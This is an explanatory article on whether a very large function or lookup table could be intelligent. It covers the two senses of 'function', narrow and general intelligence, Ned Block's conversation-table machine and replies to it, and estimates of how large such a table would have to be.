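# Narrow functions and general intelligence: can a very big function be intelligent?

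## What it means to call intelligence a function

Researchers in artificial intelligence and philosophers of mind have long disagreed over what intelligence is. One view is that it is only the ability to perform a specified function, such as playing chess or continuing a text. The other is that it is general, an ability to handle, or learn to handle, tasks that nobody specified in advance. Chess computers drew attention to the disagreement in the 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else. Language models have made it harder to settle. A language model is a neural network (a very large formula whose numbers a computer adjusts to fit examples) that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further afterwards. That description suggests a single task, but the same system drafts contracts, writes software and proves theorems.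 A common response is that it is still only a very big function.

How much force this response has depends on what "function" means, and the word has two meanings.

### A job and a mapping

In everyday English, a thing's function is its job. A kettle's function is to boil water, and one that doesn't has failed. In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input, with no standard of success. A rule that pairs every chess position with the worst legal move is as much a function as one that pairs it with the best. It is clearer to use "function" or "mapping" only in the mathematical sense, and "task" for a job with stated inputs and a standard of success.

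*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, gives an example in which the same mapping does well at one task and badly at another. A robot vacuum cleaner lives in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can suck, move left, move right or do nothing. Its mapping is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Suppose the task awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. Then no other mapping has a higher expected score. If the task also subtracts a point for every move, the same mapping scores badly, because the robot keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

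Arguments about AI often switch from one sense of "function", a mapping from inputs to outputs, to another, a job. This switch invalidates the argument that a language model is narrow because it is a function and a function does one specific thing. The first premise is true of mappings, and the second is true of jobs. The same switch is also used to argue that a machine can be intelligent. On this argument, the brain computes a function because it turns inputs into outputs, and machines perform functions, so intelligence is the performing of a function and a machine that performs a big enough one is intelligent. But even if some mapping describes everything a brain does, it does not follow that there is a task such that doing it well makes a thing intelligent.

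### The proposal and its sources

In its simplest form, the proposal is that being intelligent means performing the specified task to the specified standard, and that nothing else about the performer matters. The versions in the usual sources are more qualified.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he judged "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a test of performance. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that within about fifty years, computers with about a billion binary digits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator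 would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

Turing's imitation game replaces the question "Can machines think?" but doesn't define intelligence. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the machine loses the game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it doesn't matter if a machine does win. Losing therefore proves little, though winning counts in a machine's favour. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and interprets the game as a device in a philosophical argument, which Turing never meant to be used as a literal test.

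Turing's imitation game is a single task, but its questions can cover a wide range of subjects. His samples include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, and he thought the question-and-answer method could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. He also compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Text prediction is also a single task with wide-ranging inputs, since the text to be continued may be an exam question or the first half of a proof.

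Marvin Minsky put the proposal more directly in 1968, in a definition Chollet quotes, when he called AI the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil supplied the vocabulary. In 2005 passages collected in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), he describes "narrow AI" as AI that performs a useful and specific function which once required human intelligence, and does so at human level or better. By "function" he plainly meant a job, because his magazine essay from the same year, quoted in *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005), says "specific tasks" instead. The essay's examples include routing e-mail, diagnosing heart disease and landing aircraft. Kurzweil did not think that was all there is to intelligence. He predicted that narrow AI would "become less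 narrow" as engineers combined methods and the domains widened, so he can be cited in support of the idea that enough widening turns a narrow system into a general one.

Chollet contrasts Minsky's definition with one that goes back to John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who held that AI is about getting machines to do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. Chollet also explains why the task-based definition seemed so natural. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would have served for many other things, so skill at chess is good evidence of a person's intelligence. A chess program may owe its skill to the work of the people who wrote it, in which case the skill is evidence of their intelligence. Some observers have complained that critics move the goalposts each time a machine succeeds at a task, by no longer calling that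 task intelligent. On Chollet's account the critics were right to do this, because skill at the task had only ever been a sign of the more general abilities people used to learn it.

That seems correct about chess, but it is less clear that the argument rules out performance in general as evidence of intelligence. Chollet himself makes an exception for the task of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks, and a varied enough performance might be hard to explain by preparation alone. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue along these lines in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that current systems are generally intelligent. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their evidence as a series of tiers: adequate conversation, then olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, then revolutionary discoveries. Chen, Belkin and colleagues judged early in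 2026 that the leading language models had reached the first two. A reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that they shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Many writers use the second term to mean human-level intelligence, which is a stronger claim than general intelligence alone.

### One mapping, two mechanisms

A mapping specifies which output goes with each input, but not how to get from one to the other. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the small example of a program that needs the product of any two whole numbers from 1 to 100. A programmer can store all the answers in a table of 10,000 entries, with 100 rows and 100 columns. To multiply 37 by 52, the program looks up row 37, column 52, and finds 1,924. Or the programmer can write a short procedure, such as the one children learn at school, which multiplies 37 by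 50 to get 1,850 and 37 by 2 to get 74, then adds the results to get 1,924. The first method uses a lookup table, which carries out a function by storing every input with its output and computing nothing.

The two programs give the same answers for all 10,000 pairs, so they compute the same mapping over those inputs, though their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. The table has no entry for 101 times 3, but the school procedure gives 303 without any change. Strictly speaking, the procedure computes a larger mapping that agrees with the table on every pair the table contains. This is the difference between memorisation, which gives right answers only for inputs already stored or seen in training, and generalisation, which gives right answers for new ones. The difference shows up in the answers only when someone asks for a product outside the original list.

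Russell and Norvig draw the same contrast between an "agent function", the abstract mapping from everything an agent has perceived to what it does next, and an "agent program", the mechanism that produces the behaviour. They illustrate it with the printed tables of square roots that engineers and schoolchildren used until the 1970s, which a five-line program has since replaced. The program uses Newton's method, which guesses a root, divides the number by the guess, averages the result with the guess, and repeats. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, which is accurate to within a few millionths. Russell and Norvig see the central challenge of AI as doing for intelligent behaviour in general what Newton's method did for square roots.

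A related distinction, between function-based and model-based AI, concerns how people build a system. In function-based work, an engineer fits a mapping directly to examples, such as from pixels to the word "dog". In model-based work, the system represents how some part of the world works and reasons from that to an answer. To predict high tide in a harbour, one could fit a curve to past dates and times, or one could represent the moon, the sun and the shape of the sea bed. The two forecasts may be equally good on an ordinary day, but if someone builds a breakwater across the harbour mouth, the forecaster can add it to the model and not to the fitted curve. "Function" again has its mathematical sense, but here it also suggests that no reasoning happens between input and output. This can mislead, because the model-based forecaster also maps dates to times, and because the way a system is built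 does not by itself determine what it does internally.

The same difference appears between people. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises a separate list of turns for each place she goes, such as the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth memorises a map of the town. Alice may well drive her own routes faster than Beth, who has to stop and plan. But Beth can plan a route to somewhere new, while Alice would need directions. Knowing the map also helps Beth with other tasks, such as avoiding rush-hour traffic or laying out the streets of another town.

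Alice could memorise more routes. In a town with 200 places worth visiting, there are 39,800 trips from one place to another, and if she knew them all she would match Beth on every one until a road was closed. She could then memorise a second set of routes for that closure, and further sets for every other closure. Asking whether she would at some point know the town, rather than just a list of routes, is a small version of asking whether a very big function can be intelligent.

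### Why "only a function" excludes nothing

People also respond to their surroundings, so they can be described as mappings. What a person does next depends on memory as well as the present moment, so the input has to be the person's whole history. Turing describes a simple machine that works this way. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. Whether the lamp is on now depends on every lever setting so far. A table of histories for the twentieth second alone would need 1,048,576 rows, one for each sequence of twenty settings. A table with six entries, giving the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting, works for any number of seconds. Both tables give the same mapping from histories to lamp at the twentieth second, so the mapping does not determine which table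 is in use.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define every agent as a function, written π, that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Using probabilities lets the definition include agents that act partly at random. The definition puts no limit on what happens inside the agent, and they note that π could be an algorithm or "even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".

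For a person, the table would be finite if the senses can distinguish only a finite number of signals in a second. Since a life has a limited number of seconds, there would be a finite number of histories a person could live through, and one could in principle write an action, or a set of probabilities, beside each. If the senses instead register continuous differences, the table would be infinite, but there would still be a mapping.

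"It is only a function" is as true of Kasparov as of Deep Blue, so it can't justify denying intelligence to just one of them. People who say it usually mean something more specific, such as that the system only looks up stored answers or can do only one task. Those claims may well be true of a given system, but supporting them takes evidence about that system beyond the fact that it is a function.

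### Narrow, general and universal

A narrow system performs only one task or a small fixed set of tasks, no matter how well it performs them. Deep Blue is the usual example. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

General intelligence is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of tasks not fixed in advance. It comes in degrees. The method behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, led to a variant that broke records in chess and also played Atari video games. That made it more general than the method behind the chess program Deep Blue, although it still couldn't do everyday tasks such as buying milk. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that generality can't be measured on a single scale, because there are very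 many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. A system may be better than people at some kinds of task and far worse at others.

Universal intelligence is success across all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could in principle simulate. It is an ideal that is useful for building formal measures, but no finite system reaches it. People, for example, cannot learn to play chess unaided as well as the best machines. Someone who argues that human intelligence is not general because there are things humans cannot learn is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

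*Extended Intelligence* (2022) raises a difficulty for the middle term. Any suite of tests, however many tasks it contains, is itself one specific task, namely scoring well on that suite. A test of generality may therefore amount to just another specified function. The definition still holds, because it covers tasks that nobody fixed beforehand. But the objection shows that no list of tests can settle by definition whether a system is general. A high score is evidence about how the system would do on other tasks, and the strength of that evidence has to be assessed case by case.

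With the terms in place, the dispute comes apart into three questions, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on the others.

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that performance is not enough for intelligence, and that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, base their case on what systems can do.

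Definitions of intelligence differ on whether it requires breadth or learning. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Pei Wang's definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents alongside theirs, is the capacity to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. If Alice had memorized every route in every town, she would have breadth without having adapted to anything.

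A function can be big because its table has many entries or because its inputs cover many kinds of problem. The multiplication table could grow a thousandfold in the first way and still only multiply. Text prediction is big in both ways. Size may also matter indirectly, if beyond a certain point the stored answers would take up more space than any physical system has and only something like Beth's map would fit.

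## Thought experiments about a machine that stores every answer

Nobody would call a multiplication table intelligent, and one obvious reason is that it can't answer questions it doesn't list, such as 101 times 3. A table that lists every answer is a harder case. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold an hour's conversation on any subject by looking up what to say. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence at all, and that intelligence therefore can't be defined purely in terms of performance. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott traces the idea to a passing remark by John McCarthy in 1956. McDermott does not accept Block's argument, though he observes that almost everyone who hears it does.

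### The definition Block set out to refute

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, so a dull person is as intelligent in this sense as a clever one. He argues against the view that whether a system is intelligent depends only on what it does or would do.

Turing's game suggests the simplest definition of intelligence, which is that a system is intelligent if it passes the test. A machine that passed by luck would then count as intelligent. Requiring a disposition to pass rules out luck, but the outcome still depends on the judge, who might reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words and answering with stock phrases. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought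 it absurd that whether a machine thinks should depend on how gullible people are.

Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. He assumed that someone could define, without mentioning minds, which replies are "sensible" at each point in a conversation. He doubted that anyone could, but wanted to give the opposing view its best chance. He also replaced the disposition with a capacity, because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid can have the capacity to reply sensibly without the disposition to do so. Conversational intelligence then becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those the other party could have made but didn't.

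This definition is hard to refute with the usual arguments against behaviourism, the view that mental states are only patterns of behaviour or tendencies to behave. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and others who show it perfectly without feeling it. The second kind of case doesn't seem to work for intelligence, because a person would seem to need intelligence to fake it well enough to answer any question sensibly. Block needed an example of something that could give such answers without being intelligent.

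### The machine

People type at a limited speed on keyboards with a finite number of keys, so two parties could type only a finite number of strings of text in an hour. Most of these strings are gibberish. Block imagines a large team of programmers going through them and recording on tape every one that reads as a conversation in which the second party's remarks make sense.

The judge types a remark, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second remark, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and types its fourth remark. It continues this way until the hour is up.

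A second version arranges the conversations as a tree, which avoids storing the same openings repeatedly. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge could type next, and so on. Imagining how a particular person would answer helps them write the replies. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block's later restatement, uses his Aunt Bubbles, whose strange nephew has brought her to the teletype. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she says to ask her nephew, who is the professor. The tree also includes a reply to a row of alternating x's and y's, in which she says that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

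The machine is intelligent by the definition, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it, just as a child does however hard the parents worked.

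The machine also differs from a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the question and thinks of an answer, so the radio itself has no capacity to reply. Block's programmers finished their work before the conversation began and receive no signal from the judge, so the machine itself has the capacity that the definition requires.

The argument also applies to behaviour other than typing. If the senses distinguish only a finite number of signals, programmers could in principle use a table to give a robot every behavioural capacity that a person has. Block argues that a being with such senses could still be intelligent, since nobody would call Martians unintelligent merely because their eyes worked like film cameras and delivered grids of black and white dots.

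Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

### Minds built differently from ours

Even if intelligence depends on internal processing, Block does not think that processing has to resemble a human's. He again uses Martians as his example. Humans and Martians trade, enjoy each other's films and write for each other's journals. Their psychologists then discover that the two species think by quite different mechanisms, as if their designers had made different engineering choices. For instance, one species might reason directly in the sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says that denying the Martians intelligence for this reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

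Psychologism doesn't require a machine to process information as people do, because it rules out at least one way of producing behaviour without ruling out the others. Block later explained more clearly that he objects to the Aunt Bubbles machine because its way of processing information is unintelligent, not because it differs from ours.

A critic can still ask who decides what counts as intelligence. Beings that searched tables might have "shmintelligence", the critic could say, and look down on humans for lacking it. Block answers that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he can't say much more than this, but he doesn't think he has to, because anyone could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even without a better definition to offer.

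That reply is fair if the aim is only to refute a definition, but it is less help in judging an unfamiliar system that isn't a table, because Block doesn't say how much richness is enough or how to recognise it.

### Has Block only redefined the word?

Block argues that adding a condition about what goes on inside does not give the word "intelligence" a new meaning. People normally judge intelligence by what others say and do, but he argues that our ordinary concept already allows performance to mislead. In his example, Jones, an ordinary chess player, plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and continues this way, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Jones is certain to score one point out of two, either by drawing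 both games or by winning one and losing the other. An onlooker would take him for a genius, and would change their mind on learning how he did it, without changing what they meant by "genius".

Block supports this with Putnam's point about words for natural kinds, such as "water". People recognise water as the clear, tasteless liquid in lakes, but its chemical structure is what makes it water, so another liquid could look and taste the same and not be water. If "intelligence" works like this, something could show all the usual signs of intelligence and still not be intelligent. It is not obvious that the word does work like this. Block himself uses the Martians to suggest that there may be no single natural kind of processing behind all intelligent behaviour, in which case intelligence may have nothing that corresponds to water's chemical structure.

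The chess story shows that people care about more than results. But Jones is more like the radio than the table, because he needs two live grandmasters and couldn't play a decent game alone, whereas Block's machine stores its whole repertoire. Block says in a note that a machine with the same tapes would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it instead of programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary. So he doesn't think the machine is unintelligent because it echoes somebody else's intelligence. His case depends on a direct judgement about its processing, and the story about Jones won't persuade readers who don't share that judgement.

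### Intelligence as the avoidance of search

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. If each step of a problem offers ten choices, there are 100 ways to take two steps, 1,000 ways to take three, and a hundred billion billion ways to take twenty. An intelligent system finds good answers without going through them all. This suggests amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to give sensible replies by a method that averts the explosion. The amended definition seems to exclude a table with an entry for every possible conversation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed this objection on Block at a conference in 1978 and said that he accepted the amended definition.

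Block first replies that the amendment gives him what he wanted, since it puts a condition on how the system produces its replies. He then asks what "averts" means. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough to finish the task, his machine might qualify, because a variant that uses less storage might be small enough for a test of reasonable length. If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also rely on methods that need exponentially more resources as problems get longer, and may succeed only because the problems are short.

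The first reply seems right, but it counts only against behaviourists. Someone who wants to know what intelligence is can accept the amendment and agree with Block that the insides matter. The dilemma is weaker, because whether any table could postpone the explosion for long enough depends on how large the table would have to be, and Block offers little beyond confidence in technical ingenuity. The other half treats averting the explosion as all or nothing. A defender of the amendment could say that intelligence comes in degrees, and that a system is more intelligent the further it gets with given resources.

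Block also thinks the amendment is ad hoc, and that other unintelligent machines would satisfy it. One of them predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block thinks that when such a machine imitated a philosopher, it would only be working out where particles go, not doing philosophy. Another machine is a robot whose computer works from a description of the person's psychological mechanisms. Block asks the reader to imagine replacing the computer with a tiny person who knows only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, describing how the imitated mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person deduces that the right noise is "Heraclitus" and makes the robot produce it, without understanding the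 question or the answer.

Block claims only that these machines are "arguably" unintelligent and concedes that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. Many people who agree with him about the table will disagree about these machines. A step-by-step simulation of someone's reasoning has a part for each part of the reasoning, so it seems to have whatever richness the table lacks.

### The table as an optimised program

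McDermott's objection starts with a different account of how the table might be made. He assumes that a computer program could model a person well enough to have that person's beliefs and intentions, leaving open whether it would have conscious experience. He claims only that cognitive science has to treat such a program as an open possibility, not that anyone can write one. Anyone who rules it out already thinks that no program could be intelligent, so they don't need Block's machine to show it.

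The program models an aunt of the kind Block imagined. It runs in a loop, in which it reads a message, works out a reply from its stored beliefs, types the reply and updates the beliefs. McDermott shows how to convert this program into a table without changing its behaviour at any step. The first step adds a countdown that stops the loop after an hour. The next step replaces the instruction to read and react to a message with a separate case for each message the judge could type. Within each case, the message and the aunt's current beliefs are now fixed, so the converter can work out the reply in advance and replace the reasoning with an instruction to print that reply. It then does the same for the second message within each case, then for the third, until the countdown reaches zero.

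The result is Block's table, a gigantic list of instructions that each give the reply to print after the judge has typed a particular sequence of messages. The store of beliefs is gone, and the aunt's belief that her husband is called Herb remains only in the huge number of entries where the reply is "Herb".

Optimising compilers, which rewrite a programmer's code to run faster, routinely make small changes of this kind. McDermott finds no plausible point in the series at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table, and that nobody can therefore dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent. He thinks people resist this because they picture a clerk looking things up and notice that the clerk understands nothing. In his view, the whole table should be compared with a person, and the clerk is a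 misleading image for one part of it.

Arguments that proceed by small steps need care, since day turns into night without any plausible moment at which it happens. The multiplication program from the last section shows the difficulty. To convert the school procedure into a table, the converter runs it on each pair of numbers and stores the answer, such as 1,924 for 37 and 52. After 10,000 runs it can discard the procedure. The finished program gives the right answer for 37 times 52, but it no longer multiplies anything, because all the multiplying happened during the conversion. The same seems true of the aunt. McDermott calls the conversion mindless, and its rules are, but to find each reply in advance the converter has to do the reasoning the program would have done.

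McDermott's treatment of the programmers supports the same conclusion. He won't allow a team of people to write the table, because he thinks the judge would then really be talking to the team. An actor who answers live as the aunt is plainly cheating. Now suppose a crowd of actors stays one message ahead, each preparing a reply to one message the judge might type, and the judge receives the reply that fits. The judge is still talking to the actors, after a short delay. The actors could stay two or three messages ahead, or record the entire tree before the judge sits down, and McDermott sees no length of delay at which the judge stops talking to them. But if delay makes no difference with actors, it is hard to see why it should with a program. The judge would then be talking to earlier runs of the intelligent program, and the table would be a recording of them.

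Even so, McDermott gives some reason to doubt that a lookup program must lack mental states. He argues that the table program could, in a precise sense, remember being set three arithmetic problems, because its position in the table matches a state in which the original program remembers them, and its later replies depend on that position. It never remembers looking anything up, however. Block can accept all of this and still deny that remembering in this sense requires thought.

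### Whether its conversation would give it away

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects an assumption shared by all the views discussed so far, that the machine's side of the conversation would be faultless. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On this account, Block's example supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami sides with Wittgenstein, who held that, as far as psychology is concerned, the internal processes may be chaotic.

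In John Searle's Chinese room story, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Ben-Yami (1993) points out in *A note on the Chinese room* that the man couldn't correctly answer "What is the time?", and argues that any way of giving the room this ability would also give it understanding.

A table that takes only typed words as input has the same trouble. Block answers a similar complaint, that the machine wouldn't know the latest news, by saying that an intelligent castaway wouldn't either, and that someone in a windowless room might not know the time. But a person at a teletype would notice how quickly the words arrived. McDermott imagines a judge who types "Mary had a little lamb" once slowly and once quickly, then asks which was which. McDermott avoids the problem by having each message arrive all at once. Block could count the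 timing as part of the input and add an entry for every pattern of pauses. The table would be far bigger, but it would pass. A critic who thinks the machine's fault lies in its behaviour therefore needs to find a difference that no larger table could remove.

The time limit may be one difference in behaviour between the table and a person. A table written for one hour has no entry for the sixty-first minute. Block replies that for a test of any given length there could be a table that passes it, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. Both points are true, but someone who can talk for an hour can usually go on for another without having prepared it, while the table can't go beyond what it stores. Block accepts that people with unlimited memory and motivation might be able to go on for ever, and that his machine could not. He argues that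 a behaviourist can't use this difference, because doing so means distinguishing the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, which are internal. He adds that it is logically possible for the strings on the tape to keep growing sensibly for ever with nobody writing them, which would remove the last difference in behaviour but would take endless luck.

### Where the table came from

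Yudkowsky objects to luck of this kind. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, he considers a table that reproduces everything a particular human being would do, and asks how it came to exist. Philosophers don't usually have to explain where their examples came from, but here the origin matters because almost every possible table produces nonsense. If someone filled the 10,000 cells of the small multiplication table with random numbers from 1 to 10,000, the chance of getting every product right would be one in 10<sup>40,000</sup>. A table that could hold a conversation would be far less likely to arise by chance.

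The obvious way to get a table that answers like a person is to compute it from a specification of a human brain. The table then relays what that brain would say, as a mobile phone relays the words of the person at the other end. Someone might instead generate an immense number of random tables and choose one that behaves like a person, but then its humanlike behavior comes from whatever did the choosing. If a philosopher insists that the right table turned up by chance, Yudkowsky replies that the philosopher chose it by stipulating a table that talks as a thinking being would.

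His conclusions are about consciousness. He argues against the possibility of philosophical zombies, beings that behave just like people but have no experiences, and claims that anyone who traces talk about consciousness back to its source will generally find something conscious. He says that, in his opinion, a table that really did arise by chance would not be conscious. Even if he is right, such a table might still be intelligent, since a system might be able to reason without experiencing anything.

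The question about origins still helps explain why good performance is strong evidence of intelligence, even if Block is right that it isn't proof. Correct answers across a huge range of questions need an explanation, and intelligence is a common one, though it may belong to the maker and not the machine, as Chollet observed of chess programs. The explanation doesn't always have to be an intelligent maker, either. Natural selection involves no thought, yet it produced human brains, which are as improbable as anything in the argument.

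### From possible machines to real ones

In a forum discussion, under the name NedBlock (2010), Block wrote that his machine is impossible but that this doesn't matter because his point is conceptual. If "intelligent" meant "able to reply sensibly", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and couldn't exist under any laws of physics. A single coherent description of such a machine would therefore refute the definition. Anyone who shares Block's intuition about the table should accept that performance does not logically entail intelligence, though someone persuaded by McDermott to doubt that intuition can withhold judgment.

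We can't tell from the argument how often real systems that perform well are unintelligent. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing was not offering a definition. They say he needed only the claim that, in the actual world, machines that do well in his game think, and that a machine that couldn't exist in the actual world is no counterexample. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber goes further in the post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), which discusses his argument that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test.

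Block sketched a smaller version of his machine that he thought might be physically possible. It would combine a limited number of conversation trees with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, and would imitate someone who gets bored, misreads things and rambles. McDermott replies that if what Block calls tricks work, they are AI research. If a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later, the pure table needs a separate branch for Pradeep and for every other name he might have given. A programmer can save space by storing the name and inserting it where it belongs in one shared branch. The program then uses a stored fact, which the pure table never does. McDermott thinks this kind of shortcut would barely reduce the total size, and that a serious reduction would require the program to represent knowledge, handle grammar and meaning together, and follow a conversation from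 topic to topic. A program that did all this might have the richness that Block found missing, but someone would have to examine how it works to find out.

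## How large a table of answers would have to be

Block's machine needs a stored reply to everything a judge might say at every point in a conversation. Estimates of the number of replies help show whether any real system, however big, could work this way.

### Counting the conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block gives one estimate as part of an objection that he goes on to answer. The psychologist George Miller had calculated that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word English sentences. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10<sup>15</sup>, so there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible hour-long conversations. The observable universe is usually estimated to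 contain around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

The number of sensible things to say at each turn is an arbitrary assumption, but even if it were only a hundred, there would still be 10<sup>200</sup> conversations. Arranging the table as a tree makes it smaller, because the tree branches only at the judge's fifty turns. Under the original assumption, it would still have 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

Block also suggests holding the test in Basic English, a simplified version of the language with 850 words. Twenty remarks of ten words each make 200 words, which can be chosen in 850<sup>200</sup> ways, or about 7.65 × 10<sup>585</sup>. This overstates the number of real conversations because most of these strings are gibberish, but the machine must also have replies for when the judge types gibberish. Counting only the judge's ten remarks gives about 8.7 × 10<sup>292</sup>.

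McDermott allows the judge much longer messages, up to 500 characters. Even after limiting the judge to mostly common words, he finds about 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible messages for a single turn. For fifty exchanges, he puts the whole tree at about 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes. His figures multiply to more than 10<sup>18,000</sup>, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

These totals differ enormously because they use different guesses about vocabulary, message length and what counts as sensible. In all of them, though, the exponent grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, so doubling the length squares the number of entries.

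### How long a table could last

Shieber turns the question round and asks how long a conversation a table could sustain if it filled all the storage available. The calculation in Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses the formula

T = log<sub>2</sub>(S) / β

where T is the length of the test in seconds, S is the storage capacity in bits, and β is the number of bits the conversation conveys each second. A bit of conversation is a choice between two equally likely continuations, so each one doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover. The logarithm, log<sub>2</sub>(S), is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to S. The formula is generous to the table, since it allows only one bit of storage per conversation, which is much less than a reply would need.

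Shieber calculates β from estimates of how predictable English is. After "th", for instance, the next letter is very likely to be "e", so an "e" there conveys little information. He assumes that each character conveys about one bit and each word about five, which is equivalent to choosing each word from 32 equally likely ones. This gives 2<sup>100</sup> twenty-word sentences, or about 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which agrees with Miller's figure. At a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, β is 16.7 bits a second, so each further second of talk makes the table about 100,000 times bigger.

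For S, Shieber first imagines a store the size of the universe that holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides about 1.6 × 10<sup>-35</sup> metres long. Physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down at this scale. The store would hold about 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits. Taking the logarithm gives 610 doublings, and dividing by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds, which is about a quarter of a second too long because of a slip in converting metres to Planck lengths. Shieber's universe has a radius of 6.9 billion light years, several times less than current estimates for the observable universe, but a radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds.

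A machine that size couldn't use most of its memory, because a signal from the far side would take billions of years to arrive. In a test lasting 36.6 seconds, only storage within about 36.6 light-seconds could affect the replies. That smaller store could hold enough answers for a test of only about 27.2 seconds, in which only storage within 27.2 light-seconds could affect the replies. Repeating the calculation quickly brings the limit to 27.1 seconds. This limit doesn't depend on the size or age of the universe, because the length of the test limits how much storage is within reach.

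| Storage | Seconds of talk | Words at 200 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Whole universe, one bit per Planck volume, ignoring signal time | 36.6 | 122 |
| Same density, near enough for a signal to arrive during the test | 27.1 | 90 |
| Same density, size of the Earth | 25.2 | 84 |
| Same density, one-mile radius | 23.1 | 77 |
| One-mile radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 | 19 |

The last row uses a storage density that Shieber considers more reasonable. Some work in quantum gravity implies that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume, which would cut the 27 seconds to about 18.

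A neural network with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. By the same formula, a table of that size could only cover conversations up to 2.6 seconds long, or about nine words.

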